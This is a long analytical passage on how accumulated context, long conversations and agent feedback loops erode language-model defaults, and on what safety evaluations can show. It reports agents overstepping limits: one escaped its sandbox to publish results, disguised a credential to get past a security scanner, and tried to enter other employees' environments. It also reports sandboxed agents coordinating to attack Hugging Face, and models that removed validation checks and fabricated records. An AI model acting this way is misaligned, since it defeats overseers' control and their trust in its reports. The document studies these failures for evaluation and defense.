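Another way to test the odds calculation is to add evidence a little at a time and see whether a model's behavior follows the predicted curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for how likely a model is to produce the next example of a task after seeing n examples. With two competing tasks, the odds behind their formula are

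log odds = log(ρ₁/ρ₂) + Kn log(P₁/P₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior weights of the tasks, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of a single example under each task, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from the examples. If P₁ is 0.9, P₂ is 0.3 and K is 0.5, each example adds about 0.55 nats.

Arora and colleagues first trained small transformers on sequences from five equally common artificial sources. As expected, the priors they recovered from the fitted curves were roughly equal. When they fitted the Bayesian formula to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, its typical error was 4.9% of the average probability. Three non-Bayesian formulas had errors of 6.2% to 11.4%.

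The Bayesian formula had no such advantage on real models. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, its average error in fitting the curves was 16.3%, while the other formulas' average errors ranged from 16.0% to 16.8%. Arora and colleagues therefore say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove that language models learn this way.

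They also used the formula to examine what later training changes. In the small transformers, modest amounts of fine-tuning on one source mainly changed the prior, and larger transformers needed more fine-tuning before their prior changed. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, also changed the probabilities the transformers assigned to typical examples from every source, including the preferred one. All four formulas then fitted less well.

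Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Tuning lowered the prior for unsafe behavior, but the fitted posterior still rose as examples of that behavior accumulated in the context, leveling off near its maximum. This matches the assumption in the chatbot example that retraining changes only the starting odds. However, the result comes from one pair of models and conflicts with the suggestion by Wolf and colleagues that safety training also increases the effect of each sentence. These experiments can't settle which is right, because rival formulas fit the real data equally well.

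Deliberate attacks can exploit the same accumulation of evidence, and safety training alone has not reliably stopped them.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, let the value of each example decline as examples pile up. In simplified notation, their formula is

log posterior odds = b + gNˢ

where b is the log prior odds, N is the number of examples, g sets the overall strength of the evidence, and s is less than 1. They fitted it mainly to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using yes/no questions about whether it would say things typical of five personas, such as a narcissist or someone who thinks life has no meaning. Each context contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that suited the persona.

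The model's answers followed the formula closely. Predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 on data left out of the fitting, and the correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona became more likely than the default. This is weaker evidence than a test on new personas would be, because the data left out came from the same five personas. The formula also describes averages over many contexts, so an individual conversation may depart from it.

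The chatbot example changes a lot if each message adds less evidence than the one before. Suppose s is 0.5, an invented value, so that total evidence grows with the square root of the number of messages. If the first message still adds 0.5 nats, reaching even odds takes about 760 messages instead of 28, and making rudeness a thousand times rarer adds about 950 more instead of 14. Retraining that seemed to make almost no difference in a long conversation would then be enough for nearly all users.

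Bigelow and colleagues also tested activation steering, in which an engineer adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs. Within a moderate range, steering shifted the log odds by the same amount no matter how many examples the context contained, so it acted as a change to the prior. A company could use it to alter its product's defaults without retraining the model.

### Answers that shift after talking and reading

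In these experiments, researchers filled the context with text that all pointed the same way. But in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied contexts closer to ordinary use. They asked each model a question, gave it something to do, and then asked again. They also tested whether its actions changed. For example, a model whose answer supported veganism might then have to book a restaurant.

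In some tasks, the models discussed moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for ten rounds. In others, they read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched them online, then answered survey questions about issues such as gun control. The table shows the percentage of stated views and actions that changed.

| Model | Debate: views | Debate: actions | Reading: views | Reading: actions | Research: views | Research: actions |
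|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |

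When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with facts, 72.7% of GPT-5's stated views changed. But models have no strong default on most of these questions. Geng and colleagues chose safety questions that one model in a pair would answer and the other would refuse, and moral dilemmas are hard by design. If the prior odds are 2 to 1, a single message with 0.7 nats of evidence against the default makes them even. The 54.7% figure is therefore weak evidence about defaults with odds of a million to one. Also, not every change is a fault, since a good argument ought to affect the answer to a hard question.

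In the persuasion experiments with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models' stated views changed in the early rounds and then leveled off, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A test that only asks a model for its opinion could therefore miss later changes in its actions.

The reading experiments also make it harder to treat each message or sentence as a separate piece of evidence. When Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to a survey question, the shift did not consistently shrink. Giving the model only the most relevant sentences did not reliably reproduce the shift either. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than its specific claims about the topic. This fits an account in which context is evidence about what kind of speaker should answer, but adding up relevance scores for individual sentences would not measure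 the total evidence.

The research task changed only 1.7% of GPT-5's stated views, perhaps because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents. Sampling alone can change an answer between two runs, so a shift this small is hard to interpret. When the models read progressive books, stated views that had not changed early on generally did not change even after much more reading. With conservative books, longer reading usually produced larger shifts. Geng and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the models' initial answers, which were mostly progressive and so had more room to shift in the conservative direction.

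The researchers think that GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1 changed less after reading because they are worse at learning from long contexts, so their resistance may not be a strength. A model that ignored its context would keep all its defaults, but it also couldn't learn a language such as Kalamang from a grammar book.

### Drift from the default persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked inside models for signs that a conversation is moving them away from their usual character. They had three open-weight chatbots, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester. For each chatbot, they averaged the activations across the roles and subtracted this from the average for its normal assistant character, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates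 how closely the model is keeping to its default persona.

Other language models then played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The chatbots stayed within their normal range in coding and writing conversations. They drifted well away from it when users discussed emotional problems as if in therapy, or questioned the chatbots about their own nature. This held for all three chatbots and all three models that played the users.

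Drift did not always lead to bad behavior, because some personas are harmless. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues asked a chatbot to play a role and made a harmful request in the next turn. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the chatbot complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. It very rarely gave a harmful reply after a first reply near the assistant end. In one longer case study, Llama 3.3 70B drifted during a conversation with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

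A gradual build-up of evidence doesn't fully explain this drift. The user's latest message alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. If the chatbots weighed evidence from 15 messages equally, the last one should matter much less. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation tended to produce replies near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands for self-reflection produced replies further away. A long conversation may therefore drift largely because the user's messages become more personal. Lu and colleagues point out that the two explanations are hard to separate, since each message also depends on the conversation before it.

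If evidence accumulates, testers need long conversations to find when a default fails, but if the latest message matters most, they may learn a good deal from shorter tests that include the kinds of messages people send late in a conversation. The later changes in actions that Geng and colleagues found are a reason to run long tests anyway.

Lu and colleagues conclude that training after the first stage "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona. To keep models closer to that persona, they tried activation capping, which pushes the activations back whenever they fall below a set level on the axis. On prompts designed to change the persona, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Capping changes the computation without changing the weights, so an evaluation of the uncapped model doesn't directly cover the capped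 one.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI described a similar problem in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), a statement that followed reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

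The weights stay the same, so a new conversation restores the original odds if no text carries over. This doesn't necessarily help the person, who may return to the same subject. OpenAI says it is also working on safeguards that last across conversations.

The statement is useful evidence because a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product. But it doesn't include failure rates or specify how many messages are too many.

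Newer models appear to hold their defaults for longer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also says the updated model is over 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they compare the August 15 version of the model with one launched on October 3. They therefore show what retraining can achieve, not that a frozen model became more stable.

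A company can also strengthen a default through the context. OpenAI tested adding safety summaries, which contain relevant safety information, to the context of GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model in ChatGPT. It reports that safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm, with no meaningful change in what users preferred in everyday chats. OpenAI's evaluations rated the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Any mistakes in the summaries also enter the context, and the model may treat them as evidence about the user.

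## How an agent's actions shape the history it responds to

In most of the experiments so far, a user or a researcher supplied the text that changed a model's behavior. An agent produces much of that text itself. It runs a command, reads the result, and bases its next command on a history that contains both. This is a closed loop, because the model's actions affect what it reads next.

In the model by Wu and colleagues described earlier, each step consists of two random draws, one for the agent's action and one for the environment's response:

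a_t ~ π_θ(· | h_{t−1})

x_t ~ K(· | h_{t−1}, a_t)

Here K gives the probability of each response from the environment. The loop repeats for up to H steps, and H is called the horizon. Multiplying the probabilities of all the draws gives the probability of an entire run:

P(h_H | h_0) = ∏ π_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}) K(x_t | h_{t−1}, a_t), for t from 1 to H

Freezing the weights does not fix this distribution. The first factor also depends on the harness, and the second belongs to the environment.

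In a hypothetical example, a coding agent begins 90% of its runs by running a program's tests. In the tester's environment, the tests produce a "permission denied" message 1% of the time. After that message, the agent has a 30% chance of changing the file permissions without asking. It never does this without first seeing the message, so it makes an unauthorised change in 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.27% of runs.

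On a customer's system, the message appears 20% of the time, and the same calculation gives a 5.4% chance of the unauthorised change. The agent responds to the message the same way in both places, but the change is 20 times more common on the customer's system. If a reminder to ask first in the customer's harness cut the 30% to 3%, the chance of the change would fall to 0.54%. With a different model that ran the tests half as often, the change would be half as common in each case.

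Developers accept this complication because feedback is useful. Wu and colleagues built a task in which an agent has to identify a hidden target by querying tools that vary in reliability and cost. On 256 generated tasks, an ideal agent that chose each tool after seeing the previous result averaged 0.77 points, compared with 0.68 for the best plan that fixed all its queries in advance.

### How small differences add up

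Wu and colleagues prove a bound that applies when a tester wants to know whether an agent will perform like a trusted reference agent. They measure the difference between two policies at a given history by total variation distance. If one policy deletes a file with a probability of 3%, the other deletes it with a probability of 2%, and both otherwise keep it, the distance is 0.01.

If scores for a whole run range from 0 to B and the two policies differ by at most ε at every possible history, their average scores over H steps differ by at most BHε. To prove this, we can run both policies side by side with shared random numbers, so that they choose the same action as often as possible. As long as their actions have matched, their histories are the same, so the chance that they choose different actions at the next step is at most ε. The chance that they ever choose different actions is therefore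 at most Hε. If their actions match throughout, the two runs get the same score, and otherwise their scores differ by at most B.

With B = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.01 for 10 steps and 0.1 for 100. At 1,000 steps it reaches 1, which is uninformative because two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. A more exact calculation, 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, gives 0.63, which is hardly more useful. These are worst cases, though. Two agents may diverge because one words a search slightly differently, and still reach the same result.

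Testers can't check every possible history, so they usually use histories from the reference agent's own runs. Wu and colleagues' bound still holds if ε is the average difference over those histories, because B limits the loss from a whole run, however badly it goes after the agents diverge. But some losses build up with every step. If each step off course loses one point, a run of H steps can lose up to H points, and replacing B with H turns the bound into H²ε.

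Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, found this quadratic growth when a program learns to copy an expert from examples. The learned policy influences its own future inputs, so one mistake can lead it into situations the expert never encountered.

Suppose a program has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. On average, it is off course for about 0.05 steps out of 10, 4.9 out of 100, and 368 out of 1,000. If it always recovered within five steps, it would be off course for about 5 steps out of 1,000.

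A model that closely matches an expert at every history will usually recover quickly from mistakes if the expert does. If testers have compared the two only on the expert's own histories, they can't tell whether the model will recover quickly, because an expert who makes no mistakes never demonstrates how to recover. Ross and Bagnell addressed this problem by training the program over several episodes of interaction. Testers can do something similar by letting a model act, instead of only grading its responses to recordings of a well-behaved agent.

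However, allowing a longer run does not guarantee a longer history. Wu and colleagues trained a model on tasks with up to four tool calls and then tested it on tasks that allowed eight. It used 2.8 calls on average, only 6.5% of runs went beyond four, and almost none used all eight. They therefore count a run as evidence about longer interactions only if it went beyond four calls.

### Failures that OpenAI's evaluations missed

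OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model did things that existing evaluations had not revealed.

A model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, found a significantly better training method. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment that should have blocked outside access. After working for an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and published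 the result. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

A model that stops at the first obstacle never produces the history that a persistent model has after an hour of failed attempts. Testing a model that gives up therefore reveals little about what a persistent one will do later in a run.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting submissions cite it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest. The OpenAI model's submission became part of Opus 4.7's context when Opus 4.7 read it, and Opus 4.7 then used its method and credited it.

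In another incident, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner, and said so in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss a problem that is visible only in the full history.

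OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the observed failures into new adversarial evaluations. It found that improving the model's results on these evaluations also led to safer behavior in use. It also trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, added a monitor that reviews the entire run and can pause it and alert the user, and gave users a better view of what the model had done.

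OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that the model stayed aligned for longer when trained specifically to remember them. This suggests that some of the failures happened because instructions lost influence as the history grew, though OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of this training from that of the other changes.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The missed actions included unnecessarily starting a session with safety checks switched off and trying unsuccessfully to get into other employees' computing environments. The model also issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop.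 That command had no effect only because it timed out, so the low severity rating partly reflects luck.

A replay may not repeat the original behavior. OpenAI notes that the model's choices are random and that it could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. In the closed-loop notation, both π_θ and K can make a replay diverge from the original.

OpenAI then restored limited access. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, although it is still adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The retraining changed the model's weights and the monitor changed its harness, so this record doesn't show that the original model became safe.

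A closed loop can also include other agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had launched in separate sandboxes for a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to exchange messages, and some later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines the incident, reports that in a random sample of 30 agents' runs, 9 had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent.

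The agents ran on several models, so differences in the agents' behavior may reflect different weights as well as different histories. Redwood Research estimates that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. But an agent tested alone would not have received these messages, whatever its weights.

### Adding irrelevant text

In a long run, the history contains more text, the instructions are further back, and the agent has had more chances to go wrong than in a short run. Researchers need to change one of these at a time to find out which matters.

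In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added varying amounts of padding, up to 200,000 tokens, to an agent's task. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, such as fraud, and harmless ones, all with simulated tools. They chose the easiest versions, which include step-by-step instructions, so that the agents could do the tasks without padding.

With random tokens placed after the task, the four models they tested behaved quite differently:

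- GPT-4.1-nano became more likely to refuse harmful tasks. Its refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%.
- Grok 4 Fast became less likely to refuse. Its rate started at about 80%. The paper's abstract puts the final rate at about 10%, but its results section describes a fall of only half.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding, then more often as the text approached the model's maximum length.
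- GPT-5 had a very high refusal rate that did not fall as the padding grew.

A higher refusal rate does not necessarily reflect better judgment. The padding cut GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks from 80% to 40%, so it made the model worse at its work in general. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. They also found a few cases in which the agent refused only after starting the task, when it could already have gathered information or used a tool.

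A lower refusal rate does not necessarily mean more harm either. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast scored zero on harmless tasks, so it was unlikely to carry out harmful ones. A model that refuses less and can still complete tasks is more worrying. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to this, because its scores on harmful tasks rose somewhat with up to 50,000 tokens of padding.

The kind of padding also affected GPT-4.1-nano's scores on harmful tasks, which were highest with unrelated fiction, followed by relevant Wikipedia articles, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. The total length was the same in both positions, so the distance between the instructions and the agent's next action probably matters.

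### Instructions that lose their effect

Even a moderately long conversation can weaken the effect of an instruction that the model can still read. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested this with 103 scenarios involving email, finance, files and other everyday work. In one, a user asks an agent to delete a file of experimental data, but only after backing it up. The conversation turns to other subjects, such as Bauhaus architecture and the literature of Kyoto, and then the user asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file.

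Each scenario had four versions. The history was either short or long, and the user either repeated the safety rule when resuming the task or did not. The long histories contained about 6,000 tokens of harmless chat, which the researchers had prepared in advance, in 56 to 160 messages. Each model ran each version five times. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model completed the task but broke the rule.

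| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
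| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.5 broke the rule more often only when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule. Leaving the rule out made no difference when the history was short, so the agent did not simply take the user's silence to mean that the rule no longer applied. Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest exception to this pattern. The long history greatly increased its unsafe completions even when the user repeated the rule, and when the user did not, it failed to make progress on about half of its tasks. Qwen-3.6 broke a repeated rule less often after a long history than after a short one.

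Shen and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counted a case only if the model, given the same long history, completed the task safely when the user repeated the rule and unsafely when the user did not. This happened in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's matched pairs of runs (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%). Random variation between runs cannot account for most of these cases, because it would produce about as many pairs in which the model was unsafe only when the user repeated the rule. GPT-5.5 was unsafe in 1.0% of the runs where the user repeated the rule, so at most 1.0% of pairs can fit that description.

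The rule was still in the agent's context, and Shen and colleagues point out that their comparison does not identify an internal forgetting mechanism. They do show that moving the rule closer to the new request helps. Their software saves a safety rule when the user first gives it and adds it back to the context when a related task comes up. For Qwen3.5-4B, this reduced unsafe completions from 31.1% to 4.3%, while a simple prompt reminder reduced them only to 28.0%.

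The researchers then added a second program that checks each proposed action against the saved rules before the agent can carry it out. With both programs, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions, and its rate of safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. OpenAI trained its model to remember instructions, whereas Shen and colleagues improved the results of frozen models by changing only the harness.

The software may do less well on more complicated instructions. All the rules in the main tests required the agent to do one thing before another, such as making a backup before deleting a file, and a program can easily check that order. The long histories consisted of chat on unrelated subjects, whereas a real agent's history is full of its own work, which might remind it of the rule or give it many examples of acting without following it.

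Shen and colleagues also calculate how the risk grows over a long run. If an agent has at least a probability ε of breaking a rule at each opportunity, given that it has kept the rule so far, then the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in n opportunities is at least

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If GPT-5.5's 12.4% violation rate applied to every opportunity, the chance of at least one violation in ten opportunities would be 73%. But the benchmark tested only one opportunity per run, and a reminder could lower the risk at the next opportunity.

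A small risk at every opportunity does not make an eventual violation certain. If the risks were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the agent would have a 29% chance of never breaking the rule, even over an endless run. Shen and colleagues prove that a violation is certain in the long run if the minimum risks add up to infinity, as they do when the risk never falls below some fixed positive level.

### Experience from earlier tasks

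Text about successful work can also make an agent less cautious. Some harnesses save notes on how an agent completed past tasks and load the relevant notes when it starts a new one. The agent's actions then affect its context in many later tasks, while its weights stay the same.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect experience only from harmless web and household tasks. They then gave the agents harmful requests, with up to three saved notes in the context. To control for prompt length, they also replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on which each agent behaved unsafely.

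| Model | Web: no notes | Web: notes | Web: equal-length text | Household: no notes | Household: notes | Household: equal-length text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
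| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 79.0% | 68.0% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

The notes made every model less safe in both environments. The text of equal length had little effect, though it made Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B slightly safer on household tasks. The content of the notes therefore explains most of the decline, at least at this length, which was far shorter than Hadeliya and colleagues' longest padding. The control is imperfect because detailed system instructions may encourage caution in a way that other text of that length would not.

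Zhao and colleagues read through the cases in which the notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on web tasks, they attributed half of these cases to notes describing ordinary procedures, and 45% to notes that were harmless in their original setting but risky in the new one. For example, instructions for lighting something may be fine in one household task and dangerous in another. The notes in both groups describe how to do a task but not when to stop.

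Sometimes the notes mainly improved the agent's ability. In 38.9% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's household cases, they helped it format its output correctly, so it completed a task it had previously failed because of a formatting error. A model that is safe only because it makes such errors can become dangerous when its harness improves, even if it is no more likely to attempt harmful tasks.

When Zhao and colleagues let the notes accumulate during use, unsafe behavior rose quickly at first and did not return to its original level. Loading more notes at once made the behavior worse. In a more realistic mixture of harmless and harmful tasks, notes about past refusals made the agents safer but also caused them to refuse some harmless requests. A company that shows an agent refusals to correct its bias toward action therefore risks making it less useful.

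### Pressure over several turns

An agent's mistakes can also become the basis for its later actions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent handles a building permit. According to a summary, the building has passed all its inspections, but the agent checks the original records, which show that it still needs another fire-safety inspection. The agent then wrongly reports that it found no discrepancy. The simulated user replies that, in that case, the agent should go ahead. With its own false report now part of the history, the agent closes the permit.

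In this benchmark, a second language model plays the user and writes a new message at every turn to push the agent toward unsafe behavior. The main tests allow up to four turns. To see whether more failures would appear in later turns, Jia and colleagues ran 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten, using five models.

The proportion of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%, or from 78 scenarios to 89. More than half of the increase came from long-horizon instability, in which early errors build up over many steps. The unsafe rate in that category rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. The rate for objective drift, in which the agent gradually adopts a different goal, stayed at 62.9%, although Jia and colleagues had expected both categories to be especially sensitive to longer histories.

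The longer runs also contain more attempts to persuade the agent, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of those attempts from the effect of length. The overall increase of 11 scenarios is fairly small given the uncertainty in the scoring. When people reviewed a sample of runs from the main tests, their individual labels matched the automatic judge's 78.1% of the time.

Still, the result shows that a simple calculation can overestimate failures in long runs. If every agent had the same independent chance of failing at each turn, a failure rate of 43.3% over four turns would imply a rate of about 76% over ten, but the actual rate was 49.4%. Some runs ended before the limit, which may explain part of the gap. The scenarios and models probably also differ a lot, so that vulnerable combinations failed early and the others withstood further pressure. In a separate analysis of 170 unsafe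 runs from the benchmark, 54.7% of the failures began within the first two turns.

Jia and colleagues also compared two versions of the agent's instructions. One told the agent it was trusted to work independently, and the other warned it about safety risks and actions outside its normal role. The warning reduced unsafe behavior for most models, but it helped less in the group of scenarios that includes long-horizon instability and misleading information, such as the false summary in the permit example. A general warning does not identify which statements in the agent's history are wrong.

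## What a passed evaluation establishes

Suppose a tester runs the building-permit agent through 3,000 cases and it never files a false report. This is fairly good evidence that the agent will rarely file false reports when deployed, as long as real cases resemble the test cases, but poor evidence that nobody could get it to file one.

### Existence, rates and exclusion

An evaluation can support three kinds of claim about a frozen model:

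- Existence: at least one allowed context produces the behavior. One confirmed example proves this.
- Rate: the behavior has less than a certain probability when contexts come from a stated distribution. Random samples from that distribution support this, with a margin of error.
- Exclusion: no context within a stated budget produces the behavior. A search that finds nothing supports this but doesn't prove it.

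To prove an exclusion claim, a tester would have to check every allowed context. Schuurmans and colleagues could do this with Gemini because their software only ever showed it 2,027 pairs of symbols. But ordinary users can type about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. An exclusion claim must also limit the allowed inputs, because the surjectivity theorem shows that many such claims are false if arbitrary vectors are allowed. Jiang and Haghtalab advise caution about judging a model's safety from its outputs alone, especially when people can manipulate the inputs beyond typical use.

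Success on a capability test proves that a model can do the task, but failure is only some evidence that it can't. The strength of a "pass" therefore depends on whether the developer wants the model to have the ability. With a few successes, a company can show that its model writes working software. To show that the same model can't help design a weapon, it has to rely on failures, and the experiments with deliberately hidden abilities showed how easily prompting can miss an ability.

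Propensity tests measure how often a model does something, so they support rate claims about the contexts they sample.

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs that cause harmful behavior. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report in Spanish, describes how OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to do this. The auditors found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, and fabricated records without telling the user. These findings prove that models can behave this way, but not how often they do, because the auditors were searching for harmful behavior rather than sampling ordinary work.

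A failed search is stronger evidence that a model lacks a behavior if the search method has a good record. Suppose testers plant a behavior in several models and their method finds it 80% of the time. If they think a new model has a 50% chance of having the behavior, a failed search should lower this to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%. Repeating the search may add little, because the same method will tend to miss the same things.

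### How much clean trials rule out

If a model fails with probability r in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on r is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large n, this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3.

Three thousand clean trials give an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate. If that were the true rate, one tester in twenty would still see no failures in 3,000 trials, and a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 trials can't distinguish these possibilities. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit only to about 0.16%.

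The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester samples ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and the model's behavior depends almost entirely on the prompt. The 3,000 answers then contain about as much information as 300, and the upper limit is 1%.

Sampling only one answer per prompt can miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small chatbots 313 undisguised harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

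These figures are compatible, because a model's most likely answer to a request can be safe while it still has a small chance of giving a harmful one. The larger figures depend on an automatic judge. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe answers, about 63% of requests that received only safe answers would appear to have failed at least once. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

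GenCtrl, the toolkit from Cheng and colleagues, includes a bound for testers who want to see every reasonably likely outcome, not just failures. Suppose each response falls into one of N categories. A category with a probability of at least p has at most a (1 − p)ᵐ chance of not appearing in m samples. The chance of missing one or more such categories is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the tester needs

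m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and also at least N samples. With two categories, such as safe and unsafe, and a δ of 5%, about 370 samples are enough when p is 1%. When p is one in a million, it takes about 3.7 million.

Cheng and colleagues' guarantee concerns how often an output occurs, although they describe it in terms of reachability. If an unsafe answer doesn't appear in 370 samples, the tester can be fairly confident that its probability is below 1% for inputs from the chosen distribution. Some other input may still produce it every time, and the guarantee doesn't apply to a different distribution of inputs.

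### From test contexts to real ones

Testers can still draw some conclusions about a new distribution if they know how it differs from the old one. Let T(c) be the probability that the test draws context c, U(c) the probability of that context in use, and f(c) the probability that the model fails after it. If the weights, harness and sampling settings stay the same, f is the same function in both places. The failure rate in use is then

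Σ U(c) f(c) = Σ [U(c)/T(c)] T(c) f(c) ≤ M Σ T(c) f(c)

where M is the largest value of U(c)/T(c) for any context. The last sum is the failure rate in the test, so the rate in use is at most M times the tested rate.

For example, suppose 10% of the test contexts are personal conversations and 90% are coding tasks, while the shares in use are 40% and 60%. The ratio of the share in use to the share in the test is 4 for personal conversations and about 0.67 for coding tasks, so M is 4. An upper limit of 0.1% from the test becomes 0.4% in use. The model would reach this limit if it failed in 1% of personal conversations and never in coding tasks.

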